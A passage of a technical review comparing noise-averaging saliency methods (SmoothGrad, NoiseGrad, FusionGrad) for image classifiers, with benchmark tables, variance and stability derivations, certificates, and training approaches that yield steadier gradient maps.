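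The three variances are easy to calculate for a single ReLU whose input is zero without noise. Suppose image noise and weight noise each add an independent, normally distributed amount to that input, with mean zero and the same standard deviation. The unit is on half of the time, so its derivative has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/4. For each noisy image, the unit has some probability of being on over the weight noise. This probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across noisy images, so $V_x = 1/12$. By symmetry $V_w$ is also 1/12, and the remaining 1/12 is interaction.

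Fresh pairs cost more because each needs a new set of weights. With the factor of 7.5 between NoiseGrad's and SmoothGrad's running times on a graphics processor, drawing the weights takes about as long as 6.5 gradients. For the unit on its kink, the options compare as follows:

| Way of drawing the noise for 100 gradients | Sampling error | Time, in gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 images, each used in all 10 networks | 0.13 | 165 |
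| 10 networks, each with 10 fresh images | 0.10 | 165 |
| 100 fresh pairs | 0.05 | 750 |

The scheme in the middle row has variance $V_w/10 + (V_x + V_{xw})/100$, which is never higher than the grid's. It needs 100 noise images instead of 10, but generating them takes little compute, so there is no good reason to reuse the same noisy images in every network, as in the published formula.

Whether to go further and draw more networks depends on the hardware. In the time that the grid takes, a graphics processor could handle 22 fresh pairs, with an error of 0.11, so little is gained. The best number of fresh images per network is

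$$\sqrt{\frac{t_w}{t_g} \cdot \frac{V_x + V_{xw}}{V_w}}$$

where $t_w$ is the time for drawing one set of weights and $t_g$ the time for one gradient. In the example this comes to about 4, which lowers the error only from 0.10 to 0.09. On an ordinary processor, where the gradients take most of the time, the number falls to 1 and fresh pairs are clearly best.

The appendix of the NoiseGrad paper gives the computation for $N$ samples as $N(E + (D+P)F)$. This includes drawing new image noise and new weight noise for every gradient, so the formula applies to a new pair of noisy image and noisy network each time, not to the grid in the definition. The appendix also states that the error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples. For the grid, this holds if the samples counted are the 10 images and 10 networks, but not if they are the 100 gradients.

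Bykov and colleagues found from experience that 10 noisy networks and 10 noisy images were enough, but they do not report the three variances. A user can estimate them from the 100 gradients of a grid without computing any more. At each pixel, the variance of the 10 network averages estimates $V_w + V_{xw}/10$, the variance of the 10 image averages estimates $V_x + V_{xw}/10$, and the variance left after subtracting both sets of averages estimates $V_{xw}$. If $V_w$ is by far the largest, most of the noisy images do little to reduce the variance of the final map.

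### Scores on the pasted digits

The main comparison uses handwritten MNIST digits pasted onto random CIFAR-10 photographs. Bykov and colleagues computed maps for 256 random test images with the nine-layer ResNet and scored the maps' absolute values on the four criteria. The paper does not make clear whether they took the absolute values before or after averaging, which matters for any pixel whose derivative changes sign.

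| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

All three kinds of averaging improve localisation, and the differences between them are much smaller than the improvement. The square around the digit contains 256 pixels. Of the 256 highest-scoring pixels, an average of 187 fall inside the square with the plain gradient, 212 with SmoothGrad, 214 with NoiseGrad and 216 with FusionGrad. With a random map, 64 would fall inside it.

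The paper reports that FusionGrad is significantly better than either method alone in a test that compares the methods image by image. With 256 images, such a test can detect a difference of two pixels, which is too small to notice in the maps.

The gain in faithfulness is also small. The correlation rises from 0.341 to 0.370, while the scores of individual images vary by about 0.15. SmoothGrad's gain of 0.005 over the plain gradient is negligible. On this dataset, noise in the image makes the map highlight the digit much more reliably, but it doesn't noticeably improve how well the map's scores predict the effect of turning pixels black.

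The largest differences are in max-sensitivity. FusionGrad's value is a fifth of the plain gradient's and about a quarter of SmoothGrad's. Adding noise to both the image and the weights therefore lowers max-sensitivity much more than image noise alone, at least at these noise levels.

The plain gradient scores best only on sparseness. Bykov and colleagues write that any perturbation reduces sparseness, and argue that the plain map is still the worst choice overall because it is the least faithful, least stable and least well localised. NoiseGrad reduces sparseness less than SmoothGrad does.

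### Six networks and a grid of noise levels

The same paper trained six architectures on the pasted digits and measured localisation by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random pixel inside the square scores higher than a random one outside it.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.922 | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.961 |
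| VGG11 | 0.961 | 0.971 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| VGG16 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| ResNet-9 | 0.926 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.913 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.912 | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.969 |

FusionGrad scores highest on four networks, but NoiseGrad beats it on VGG16 and ResNet-50. On VGG16, SmoothGrad scores below the plain gradient. These differences are small, between 0.003 and 0.004, but so are most of FusionGrad's leads. Its lead over NoiseGrad is largest on LeNet and ResNet-18, at 0.012.

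The ResNets have more room for improvement than the VGG networks because their plain gradient starts lower. Averaging brings all of the networks to between 0.96 and 0.985. It seems to correct a defect that affects some architectures more than others, and the kind of noise makes little difference after that.

A grid of noise levels supports this reading. Bykov and colleagues varied the image noise and the weight noise together on 200 test images and measured how much the area under the curve improved over the plain gradient's. The edge of the grid with no weight noise is SmoothGrad, and the edge with no image noise is NoiseGrad. At the best noise level on each edge, the two methods had about the same average score, but NoiseGrad's scores varied less between images. This suggests that SmoothGrad scored lower in the tables partly because of its noise level, and that weight noise has no general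 advantage over image noise in localisation.

The best point in the interior of the grid, where both kinds of noise are present, scored higher than the best point on either edge, where only one is. The paper presents this as evidence for combining the two. But a search over the whole grid includes the edges, so its best score cannot be lower than theirs. It also has many more settings to choose from, and some will score well on a given set of 200 images by luck. Choosing the noise levels on one set of images and scoring them on another would remove this advantage.

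### Other base explanations

FusionGrad can average the maps of any base explanation, and Bykov and colleagues also tried it with Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP is a relative of Integrated Gradients that adds Gaussian noise to the input and averages gradients over several reference images. They ran all three base explanations on the digits and on 250 ImageNet photographs with a ready-trained ResNet-18, using the boxes that mark the objects as masks. The localisation scores were:

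| Base explanation and images | No added noise | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, digits | 0.732 | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.844 |
| Integrated Gradients, digits | 0.640 | 0.668 | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| GradientSHAP, digits | 0.452 | 0.423 | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Plain gradient, ImageNet | 0.548 | 0.688 | 0.685 | 0.747 |
| Integrated Gradients, ImageNet | 0.527 | 0.543 | 0.597 | 0.573 |
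| GradientSHAP, ImageNet | 0.577 | 0.478 | 0.591 | 0.569 |

SmoothGrad makes GradientSHAP worse on both datasets, and much worse on ImageNet, probably because GradientSHAP already adds noise to the image. The variances of independent noise add up, so two rounds at 20 per cent of the range amount to one round at 28 per cent, well above the recommended level.

NoiseGrad applied to GradientSHAP already combines noise in the image with noise in the weights, and it has the best localisation in both GradientSHAP rows. FusionGrad adds more image noise and localises slightly worse. These rows are therefore evidence against too much image noise, not against combining the two kinds of noise.

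FusionGrad does less well when applied to Integrated Gradients. It localises worse than NoiseGrad on ImageNet but slightly better on the digits, where NoiseGrad is slightly ahead on faithfulness (0.359 against 0.354) and max-sensitivity (0.0170 against 0.0179). The paper describes these last two differences as not significant.

Noise can increase sparseness when the base explanation is Integrated Gradients or GradientSHAP, despite the paper's general remark that noise reduces it. On the digits, FusionGrad raises sparseness from 0.764 to 0.820 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.778 to 0.820 for GradientSHAP. Both base explanations multiply gradients by differences between the image and a reference image. One possible explanation is that the product stays low wherever those differences are small, however much the noise evens out the gradients.

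On the digits, the choice of base explanation affects localisation more than the choice of noise. The plain gradient without averaging scores 0.732, which is better than Integrated Gradients or GradientSHAP with any of the three noise schemes.

### The photographs

For the plain gradient, the four criteria on ImageNet were:

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness |
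|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.548 | 0.021 | 0.0275 | 0.433 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.688 | 0.033 | 0.0178 | 0.231 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.685 | 0.034 | 0.0160 | 0.295 |
| FusionGrad | 0.747 | 0.041 | 0.0036 | 0.213 |

FusionGrad's lead is much larger here than on the digits, and these results are the paper's best evidence for the method. SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad score almost the same on localisation, and FusionGrad, which combines them, does about 0.06 better than either. Its max-sensitivity is less than a quarter of NoiseGrad's. Its maps are also the least sparse.

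The faithfulness scores, in contrast, are close to useless. At a correlation of 0.041, the map accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in how much the output falls when pixels are blacked out. The test blacks out 32 pixels at a time, which is 3 per cent of a digit image but only 0.06 per cent of a 224 × 224 photograph, too few to change the output much in most cases. FusionGrad's lead may be real, but it means little because the test hardly measures anything on photographs of this size.

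The corresponding ImageNet values for Integrated Gradients appear to have been copied by mistake from the digit results. They are 0.3430 without added noise, 0.3506 for SmoothGrad, 0.3593 for NoiseGrad and 0.3537 for FusionGrad. These match the digit results to four decimal places, as do the spreads. Two different datasets and networks could not produce this match by chance, and the other two base explanations score only between 0.01 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The faithfulness of Integrated Gradients under noise on ImageNet is therefore unknown.

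SmoothGrad used noise with $\sigma = 0.4758$, which is 10 per cent of the range of rescaled ImageNet pixels, and FusionGrad used 5 per cent. According to the appendix, however, SmoothGrad used 20 per cent, which gave its best results in most of the experiments. If 20 per cent is also best for photographs, the ImageNet table understates how well SmoothGrad performs with the plain gradient.

Localisation on photographs relies on object masks, which have a known weakness, so Bykov and colleagues report only the pasted-digit scores in the main text and put the ImageNet scores in the appendix. Objects in ImageNet also often fill much of the picture, which raises the chance level and makes it hard to tell how far above chance a score of 0.548 is.

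The NoiseGrad paper also shows example maps. In one photograph of a dog, NoiseGrad highlights the nose and eyes, which SmoothGrad does not. In another, with more than one dog, the NoiseGrad and FusionGrad maps concentrate more on the right one. The researchers looked through several test images to find representative examples, so the maps illustrate the scores but add little to them.

### How much the comparison can show

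The comparison has three strengths. The pasted digits rule out the background as a source of evidence, the four criteria measure different things, and the paper reports results unfavourable to FusionGrad. However, the same group developed two of the three methods and ran all the tests, and several of its choices may have favoured the new methods.

The 5 per cent rule was tuned on the pasted digits, which gives NoiseGrad and FusionGrad an advantage on them. SmoothGrad had a similar advantage, because its noise level of 20 per cent was chosen for the quality of the resulting maps, but that choice was among only two or three conventional levels.

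The methods may also differ in how many gradients they average. With the paper's recommended settings, NoiseGrad averages 25 to 50 gradients and FusionGrad averages 100. The extra gradients would not help FusionGrad for the unit on its kink, where its 10 × 10 grid has an error of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for 50 independent NoiseGrad samples. If the interaction between image and weight noise dominates in a trained network, the grid would have the lower error. A fair test would give each method the same computing time and report how its score changes as that time increases.

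The paper's most important omission is that it doesn't measure how results vary when a network is retrained. It lists one trained network per architecture, and the spreads in its tables describe differences between images. The results show that FusionGrad beats NoiseGrad on this ResNet-9, but not that it would on one trained from a different random seed. A lead of 0.009 could easily be specific to one network, and the reversals on VGG16 and ResNet-50 are a reason to suspect that it is. The gain of about 0.1 over the plain gradient is much less likely to disappear, because averaging helped in almost every network tested.

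### Tests on other data and by other groups

The fullest later comparison of all three schemes comes from climate science. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained two small networks to identify the decade of simulated annual temperature maps from 1920 to 2080. A fully connected network classified 67 per cent of the test maps correctly, and a network with a single convolutional layer followed by max-pooling classified 71 per cent correctly. The study is only partly independent, because Anna Hedström and Marina Höhne co-wrote both this paper and the one on NoiseGrad.

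Bommer and colleagues converted each measurement into a skill score, which is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect score, and averaged it over 50 explanations. In the fully connected network, adding noise did not significantly improve stability under small changes to the input. All the methods, including the plain gradient, scored between 0.85 and 0.93. In the convolutional network, SmoothGrad and FusionGrad improved stability, and NoiseGrad reduced it. None of the three significantly improved faithfulness in either network. In the convolutional network, FusionGrad had the best localisation of all the methods.

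This contradicts the results on digits, because stability did not always improve and weight noise alone made it worse in one network. Bommer and colleagues attribute the disagreement with earlier work to the weak signal in climate data, which makes a suitable noise level hard to find.

NoiseGrad may also have looked less stable partly because its maps averaged 20 gradients, compared with 150 for SmoothGrad and 400 for FusionGrad. Unless the same noisy networks are used for every version of the input, the measured instability includes sampling error. With independent draws, this error is 22 per cent of the spread of a single gradient for 20 samples and 8 per cent for 150.

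The image noise was also very strong. Bommer and colleagues set its standard deviation to 25 per cent of the range of the whole dataset, after rescaling every grid point to a standard deviation of 1. If the extremes lie four standard deviations on either side of the mean, the range is 8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, twice that of the data. For FusionGrad, they used the same image noise with half of NoiseGrad's weight noise, which follows neither of the two rules in the original paper.

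The localisation result is also weak. All methods scored low, at most 0.33, on the target region, which was the part of the North Atlantic where the climate model shows cooling. Bommer and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong region or the wrong size. The networks may not have relied much on that region.

One result does favour combining noise in the image and the weights. In the fully connected network, Bommer and colleagues compared the map for the predicted decade with maps for other decades, which should look different. FusionGrad's maps differed more than the plain gradient's, by more than the standard error, while SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad improved on the plain gradient only slightly.

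Zhou and colleagues, who are independent of the original group, also combined image noise with NoiseGrad, but they did not measure localisation or faithfulness. They judge that NoiseGrad adds a lot of computation without substantially improving the saliency map. They also describe SmoothGrad as almost the only smoothing method in wide use.

Independent evidence for image noise alone is stronger. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares many explanation methods and tunes the settings of each. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in a 0.556 share of images for the plain gradient and 0.789 for SmoothGrad with 50 samples and 15 per cent noise. Max-sensitivity was 1.448 for the plain gradient and 0.735 for SmoothGrad. The 95 per cent intervals are far apart on both measures. Tuning for faithfulness instead of localisation selected 10 per cent noise and gave nearly the same scores.

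A literature search found no tests of NoiseGrad on vision transformers. The 5 per cent rule is based on six networks, all convolutional, and the one newer comparison that covers FusionGrad uses networks with very few layers. Anyone using FusionGrad on a transformer would first have to find a suitable level of weight noise, preferably on images such as the pasted digits.

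## Stability when the image changes slightly

On the pasted digits, averaging improved max-sensitivity more than it improved any other score. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map over a few small random changes to the image. When the noise is in the image, part of the improvement is mathematically guaranteed for any network, but the guarantee is weak for photographs. Even a perfectly stable map can be worthless as an explanation.

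### Why blurring steadies the map

Suppose the score lies between $-B$ and $B$ for every image. Stein's identity expresses the exact SmoothGrad map as a weighted average of scores. Differentiating it once more gives the second derivatives of the blurred score, which determine how fast the map changes as the image changes:

$$\nabla^2 f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\left(\frac{\epsilon\epsilon^\top}{\sigma^2} - I\right) f(x+\epsilon)\right]$$

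Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Take any direction $u$ of length 1 and write $z = u \cdot \epsilon/\sigma$, which has a standard normal distribution. Then

$$\left|u^\top \nabla^2 f_\sigma(x)\, u\right| \le \frac{B}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left|z^2 - 1\right| \approx 0.97\,\frac{B}{\sigma^2}$$

This holds in every direction, so for any two images

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x') - \nabla f_\sigma(x)\| \le 0.97\,\frac{B}{\sigma^2}\,\|x' - x\|$$

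The limit does not depend on the number of pixels, the depth of the network or the steepness of its gradients. In the earlier example, the derivative of the ripple $0.05\sin(100x)$ changes by up to 500 per unit of $x$. With $B = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.03$, the formula gives a limit of 54 per unit for the smoothed derivative, and the true maximum is 5.6.

The formula suits probabilities better than logits, which have no fixed range. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and subtracting a half leaves the gradient unchanged, so $B = 1/2$. The guarantee also covers absolute values taken after averaging, because two absolute values never differ by more than the original numbers do. It does not cover SmoothGrad-Squared. If the score is flat on one side of a point and has a tiny, very fast ripple on the other, the mean squared gradient changes sharply across that point, and the change grows without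 bound as the ripple gets faster.

### The robustness theorem

Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result, assuming instead that the gradient's length never exceeds some number $G$. The exact SmoothGrad map then changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of image change. The same limit applies to C-LIME, since its exact map is identical.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one around $x$ and one around $x'$. Both maps average the same gradient function, so they must be similar if the clouds largely overlap. But the proof contains a slip. It treats the integral of $|p - q|$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the two clouds, as their total variation distance, which is only half of that integral. The function $f(x) = M|x|$ is a counterexample to the published constant. Its gradient has length $M$, and its smoothed gradient changes at a rate of $0.80M/\sigma$ at zero, more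 than the permitted $0.5M/\sigma$. The correct limit is

$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x') - \nabla f_\sigma(x)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x' - x\| \approx 0.80\,\frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x' - x\|$$

The counterexample reaches this value, so no smaller constant would work. The conclusion that SmoothGrad is stable survives.

This version can cover logits, but the user has to know $G$. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* notes that such constants are generally intractable to compute for deep networks. For probabilities, the first formula doesn't need $G$, and at $\sigma = 0.15$ it gives the tighter limit whenever $G$ is above about 4.

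Neither formula gives a useful limit for photographs. Changing all 150,528 colour values by 1/255, which is hard to see, moves the image by a distance of 1.52. At $\sigma = 0.15$, the first formula then limits the change in the probability map to 33. But no such map can be longer than 2.7, so two of them cannot differ by more than 5.3. The distributions of noisy copies around the two images are ten standard deviations apart and share less than a millionth of their mass. If SmoothGrad maps of photographs are stable under such changes, it must be because of the particular network.

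Agarwal and colleagues tested stability in a much easier setting. They drew ten neighbours for every test point, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, and computed maps with $\sigma = 1$. With the 15 features of the company data, a neighbour is typically 0.39 away, so the noise distributions around the two points overlap by about 85 per cent. The largest difference between a point's map and its neighbours' maps, averaged over the test set, came close to zero on all three datasets. For SmoothGrad, this difference levelled off at around 200 perturbations, earlier and at a lower value than for C-LIME.

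These results agree with the theorem, but the plots compare only two smoothed methods and leave out the plain gradient. The plain gradient might also have been quite stable, because the networks used the ELU activation, whose slope normally has no jumps.

### What finite sampling adds

The guarantees cover the exact average. If a user draws 50 fresh samples for every map, the typical distance between two maps of the same image can be as large as $G\sqrt{2/50}$, or $0.2G$. Under the corrected theorem, at $\sigma = 0.15$, the exact map can change that much only if the image moves by at least 0.04. For smaller changes to the image, much of the measured instability may be sampling error.

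Using the same noise draws for both images removes most of this error from the comparison. However, the sampled map is then an average of 50 gradients that can each still jump, and someone who knows the draws can search for an image change that makes many of them jump together. The sample-size condition given by Agarwal and colleagues applies to an image chosen before the noise, so it does not cover images found by such a search.

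Agarwal and colleagues also found that maps stabilised with fewer samples when $\sigma$ was smaller, although the theorem's limit is looser for small $\sigma$. With less noise, the exact map can change faster between images, but the gradients in each average differ less from one another, so fewer samples are enough. On the company data, a network with 86 per cent accuracy needed more samples than one with 96 per cent.

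### Can a steadier map also be more faithful?

Smoothing could make a map stable by removing what the network responds to. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, studied this with a measure of error they call infidelity. Let $I$ now stand for a random change that someone subtracts from the image. The map $E(x)$ predicts that the score will fall by $I^\top E(x)$, and infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction:

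$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top E(x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

The best map depends on which changes the user cares about. Yeh and colleagues show that the plain gradient is best for vanishingly small changes to one pixel at a time. For Gaussian changes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best map is the exact SmoothGrad map at that noise level, which follows from least squares and Stein's identity.

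For the function $f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x)$ at $x = 0$, the plain gradient is 6 and SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.03$ gives 1.06. If $x$ falls by 0.001, the score $f(x)$ falls by 0.0060. The plain gradient predicts this almost exactly, while SmoothGrad predicts 0.0011. If $x$ falls by 0.1, the score falls by 0.073, and SmoothGrad's prediction of 0.106 is much closer than the plain gradient's 0.6. A test that changes the input by adding the same noise SmoothGrad uses will therefore always favour SmoothGrad.

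Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems for other cases. The first bounds the smoothed map's max-sensitivity at $x$ by the average max-sensitivity of the original maps around $x$. The smoothed map can still be more sensitive than the original at $x$. For a single ReLU at $x = 0.05$, the plain gradient does not change within a radius of 0.01, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes by up to 0.036, because it averages gradients from both sides of the kink at zero.

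The second theorem concerns infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\text{smoothed map at } x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \left(\text{average INFD of the original maps around } x\right)$$

$C_1$ is small if the effect of a change $I$ on the score varies little between neighbouring images, compared with the errors from using the neighbours' maps to predict that effect at $x$. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after errors with opposite signs cancel. Smoothing therefore helps most when the maps fluctuate much more than the score does.

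With $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, the factor is 0.63, so infidelity must fall below the neighbourhood average. If $C_1$ is 0.1 instead, the factor is 1.36, so an improvement is not guaranteed. The paper states the condition as $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, but the denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below 1/4. Both constants are maxima over all images, so they are hard to compute for a real network.

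The experiments measured the effect directly. For the plain gradient, the results were:

| Maps | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, SmoothGrad | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, map times image | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, map times image | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, map times image | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

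The changes were noisy replacements of the whole image in the first row and the removal of square patches in the others, so the test did not favor SmoothGrad by design. On the digits, SmoothGrad more than halved the infidelity of the gradient map, but reduced that of the map times the image by only about a fifth. On ImageNet it hardly reduced infidelity, though it roughly halved max-sensitivity. The paper describes an improvement on both measures for every base explanation and dataset, but the CIFAR-10 max-sensitivity above was a tie, and the ImageNet infidelity of Guided Backpropagation stayed at 0.15.

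Yeh and colleagues also computed the map that minimises infidelity for square patches. On ImageNet, it was by far the most faithful of all the methods as measured by infidelity (0.04), but also the least stable as measured by max-sensitivity (1.33).

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such measures, contrasts these theorems with earlier evidence that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. Both can be true, because the theorems guarantee an improvement only under conditions that may not hold for a particular network or noise level.

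Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption, so the right answer was known when sixteen people used saliency maps to judge which half each network relied on. People were right 47 per cent of the time with the plain gradient, 50 per cent with SmoothGrad and 53 per cent with Integrated Gradients, where guessing gives 50 per cent. SmoothGrad had reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but this didn't help people judge correctly. They were right 88 per cent of the time with the map that minimised infidelity, although its calculation compared the same two halves that they had to choose between. Each percentage is based on only 32 answers.

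### Invisible edits that change the map

Random changes are a mild test. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can edit an image imperceptibly so that its map resembles almost any chosen target, while the network's output stays nearly the same. Such an attack searches near $x$ for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|E(x') - T\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

where $T$ is the target map, $f$ stands for all the network's outputs, and $\gamma$ sets how strictly they must stay the same. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, but the attacker can replace the ReLUs with a steep softplus during the search.

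Dombrowski and colleagues use curvature to explain why small changes to an image can alter its gradient saliency map. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it leaves the score unchanged but changes the gradient's direction.

A small change to an image can alter the gradient without altering the score. For a score that depends on two pixels, $f(a,b) = b + 0.01(1 - \cos 100a)$, the gradient at (0, 0) is (0, 1), so only $b$ appears to matter. Moving to (0.0157, −0.01) leaves the score at zero but changes the gradient to (1, 1). SmoothGrad can prevent such an attack only if its noise is wide compared with the bends in the function that the attacker exploits. With $\sigma = 0.05$, it gives (0, 1) at both points to within 0.00001. With $\sigma = 0.01$, it gives (0.61, 1) at the second point, so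 the attack still largely works.

For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues derive an upper limit on the change in the map that is proportional to the sharpness $\beta$, so they propose lowering $\beta$ when computing the map. For a single unit, this has almost the same effect on stability as SmoothGrad. The softplus gradient changes by at most $\beta/4$ per unit of input, or $0.43/\sigma$ at the matching sharpness, compared with $0.40/\sigma$ for SmoothGrad.

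In these experiments, SmoothGrad and the softplus method resisted manipulation about equally well and much better than unsmoothed maps. More noise made SmoothGrad more resistant. Neither method is immune. An attacker who expects SmoothGrad can search for an image change that manipulates the averaged map, which takes about $n$ times as much computation for $n$ noisy copies.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change to the image below a given size can alter a specified feature of the saliency map. Levine, Singla and Feizi analysed a sparsified version of SmoothGrad in 2019. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this analysis requires several changes to the original SmoothGrad.

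Sparsifying helps because it puts every pixel's contribution on a known scale. Suppose that in each noisy copy a pixel gets a 1 if it ranks in the top tenth and a 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be its exact average over the noise. After any edit of length $\delta$, the new average $p'$ must satisfy

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) \le p' \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

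This follows from the overlap of the two noise clouds, and needs no knowledge of the network's steepness. A pixel with average $p$ is certain to stay ahead of one with a lower average $q$ as long as

$$\delta < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right)$$

For $p = 0.95$, $q = 0.30$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, this gives 0.16. An edit of that length could change about 1 per cent of a photograph's colour values by one brightness step. Changing all of them by one step would require an edit nine times as long. More noise covers larger edits but makes the map less local.

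The averages are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. If a pixel ranks in the top tenth in all 50 copies, the user can be 95 per cent confident only that $p$, the probability of it ranking there in any one noisy copy, is above 0.94. Making such statements about many pixels at once requires more copies.

Stability theorems for newer methods do not necessarily certify that a given network's maps are stable. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) bounds how far its maps can move, but the bound depends on how steep the network is and how fast its gradient changes. The theorem also assumes that the gradient has no jumps, which is false for ReLU networks. The paper suggests that the bound could be computed for networks designed to have a known maximum steepness, but leaves this to future work.

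### A map that ignores the image

If a saliency map is the same for every image, an attacker cannot change it by editing the image. Its certificate covers edits of any size, and its max-sensitivity is zero, the best possible score. Stability alone therefore cannot show that a map explains anything.

As the noise grows, SmoothGrad's map depends less on the image. If two unrelated photographs differ by 0.3 at a typical colour value, the Euclidean distance between them is 116. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 1{,}000$, the distributions of their noisy copies overlap by 95 per cent, so the difference between their maps must be small relative to the largest gradients. The maps agree because both describe the network's response to noise.

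The entropy-regularised method follows a path from a black image to the photograph and divides each change in the output among the pixels. It has a similar setting, a temperature that controls how evenly it divides the change. At very high temperatures, every pixel gets the same share. Raising the temperature kept improving the noise score and made the maps much more stable, but localisation and faithfulness were best at an intermediate temperature of about 3.

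At that temperature, the method had a max-sensitivity of 0.000086 on ResNet101, compared with 0.139 for SmoothGrad and 0.687 for Integrated Gradients. Part of this gap comes from scale. A map that spread the output evenly over all 150,528 colour values would have a max-sensitivity of 0.000086 if the output changed by 0.033. Scale also affects SmoothGrad's scores. Its max-sensitivity was lower than that of Integrated Gradients on all six ImageNet networks, but SmoothGrad did worse on two of them when sensitivity was divided by the size of the map. On ResNet101, this relative sensitivity was 102 for SmoothGrad and 30 for Integrated Gradients.

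SmoothGrad also had the lowest insertion score of the six methods on every network, so its stability here did not come with faithfulness. Any stability score would be more useful if reported with the typical distance between maps of unrelated images, because stability under small edits is not a merit in a method that barely changes its map even when the photograph is completely different.

### Smoothing the network instead

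The alternative is to change the network so that its plain gradient needs less smoothing, as Smilkov and colleagues did by training on noisy images. For a network trained to predict a number $y$ by squared error, a short expansion shows why this helps:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[(f(x+\epsilon) - y)^2\right] \approx (f(x) - y)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x) - y)\,\Delta f(x)$$

Once the network fits the data, the last term is close to zero and the noise acts as a penalty on steep gradients. SmoothGrad can remove the remaining fluctuation, which may be why combining it with noisy training gave the cleanest maps. Noisy training also better justifies SmoothGrad, because its noisy copies resemble the training images.

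*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reduces curvature during training in three other ways. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, flattens the angles between the network's linear pieces. Softplus activations round off the kinks where those pieces meet, and a penalty on second derivatives lowers the curvature at the training images. In the paper's illustration, the map of a network trained with all three stays almost constant along a line where an ordinary network's map changes drastically.

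*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. Adversarial training trains the network on images that have each been altered by a small change chosen to increase the loss as much as possible. The smoothing block blurs each feature map, the grid of outputs from one filter, with a 3 × 3 Gaussian kernel, then mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. Unlike SmoothGrad, the block blurs across neighbouring positions in the picture.

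They trained an ordinary network, an adversarial one, and an adversarial one with the block after its first stage. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and the map scores come from 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. For the plain gradient:

| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Sparseness | Relative output stability (lower is better) | ROAD (higher is better) |
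|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with smoothing | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
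| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

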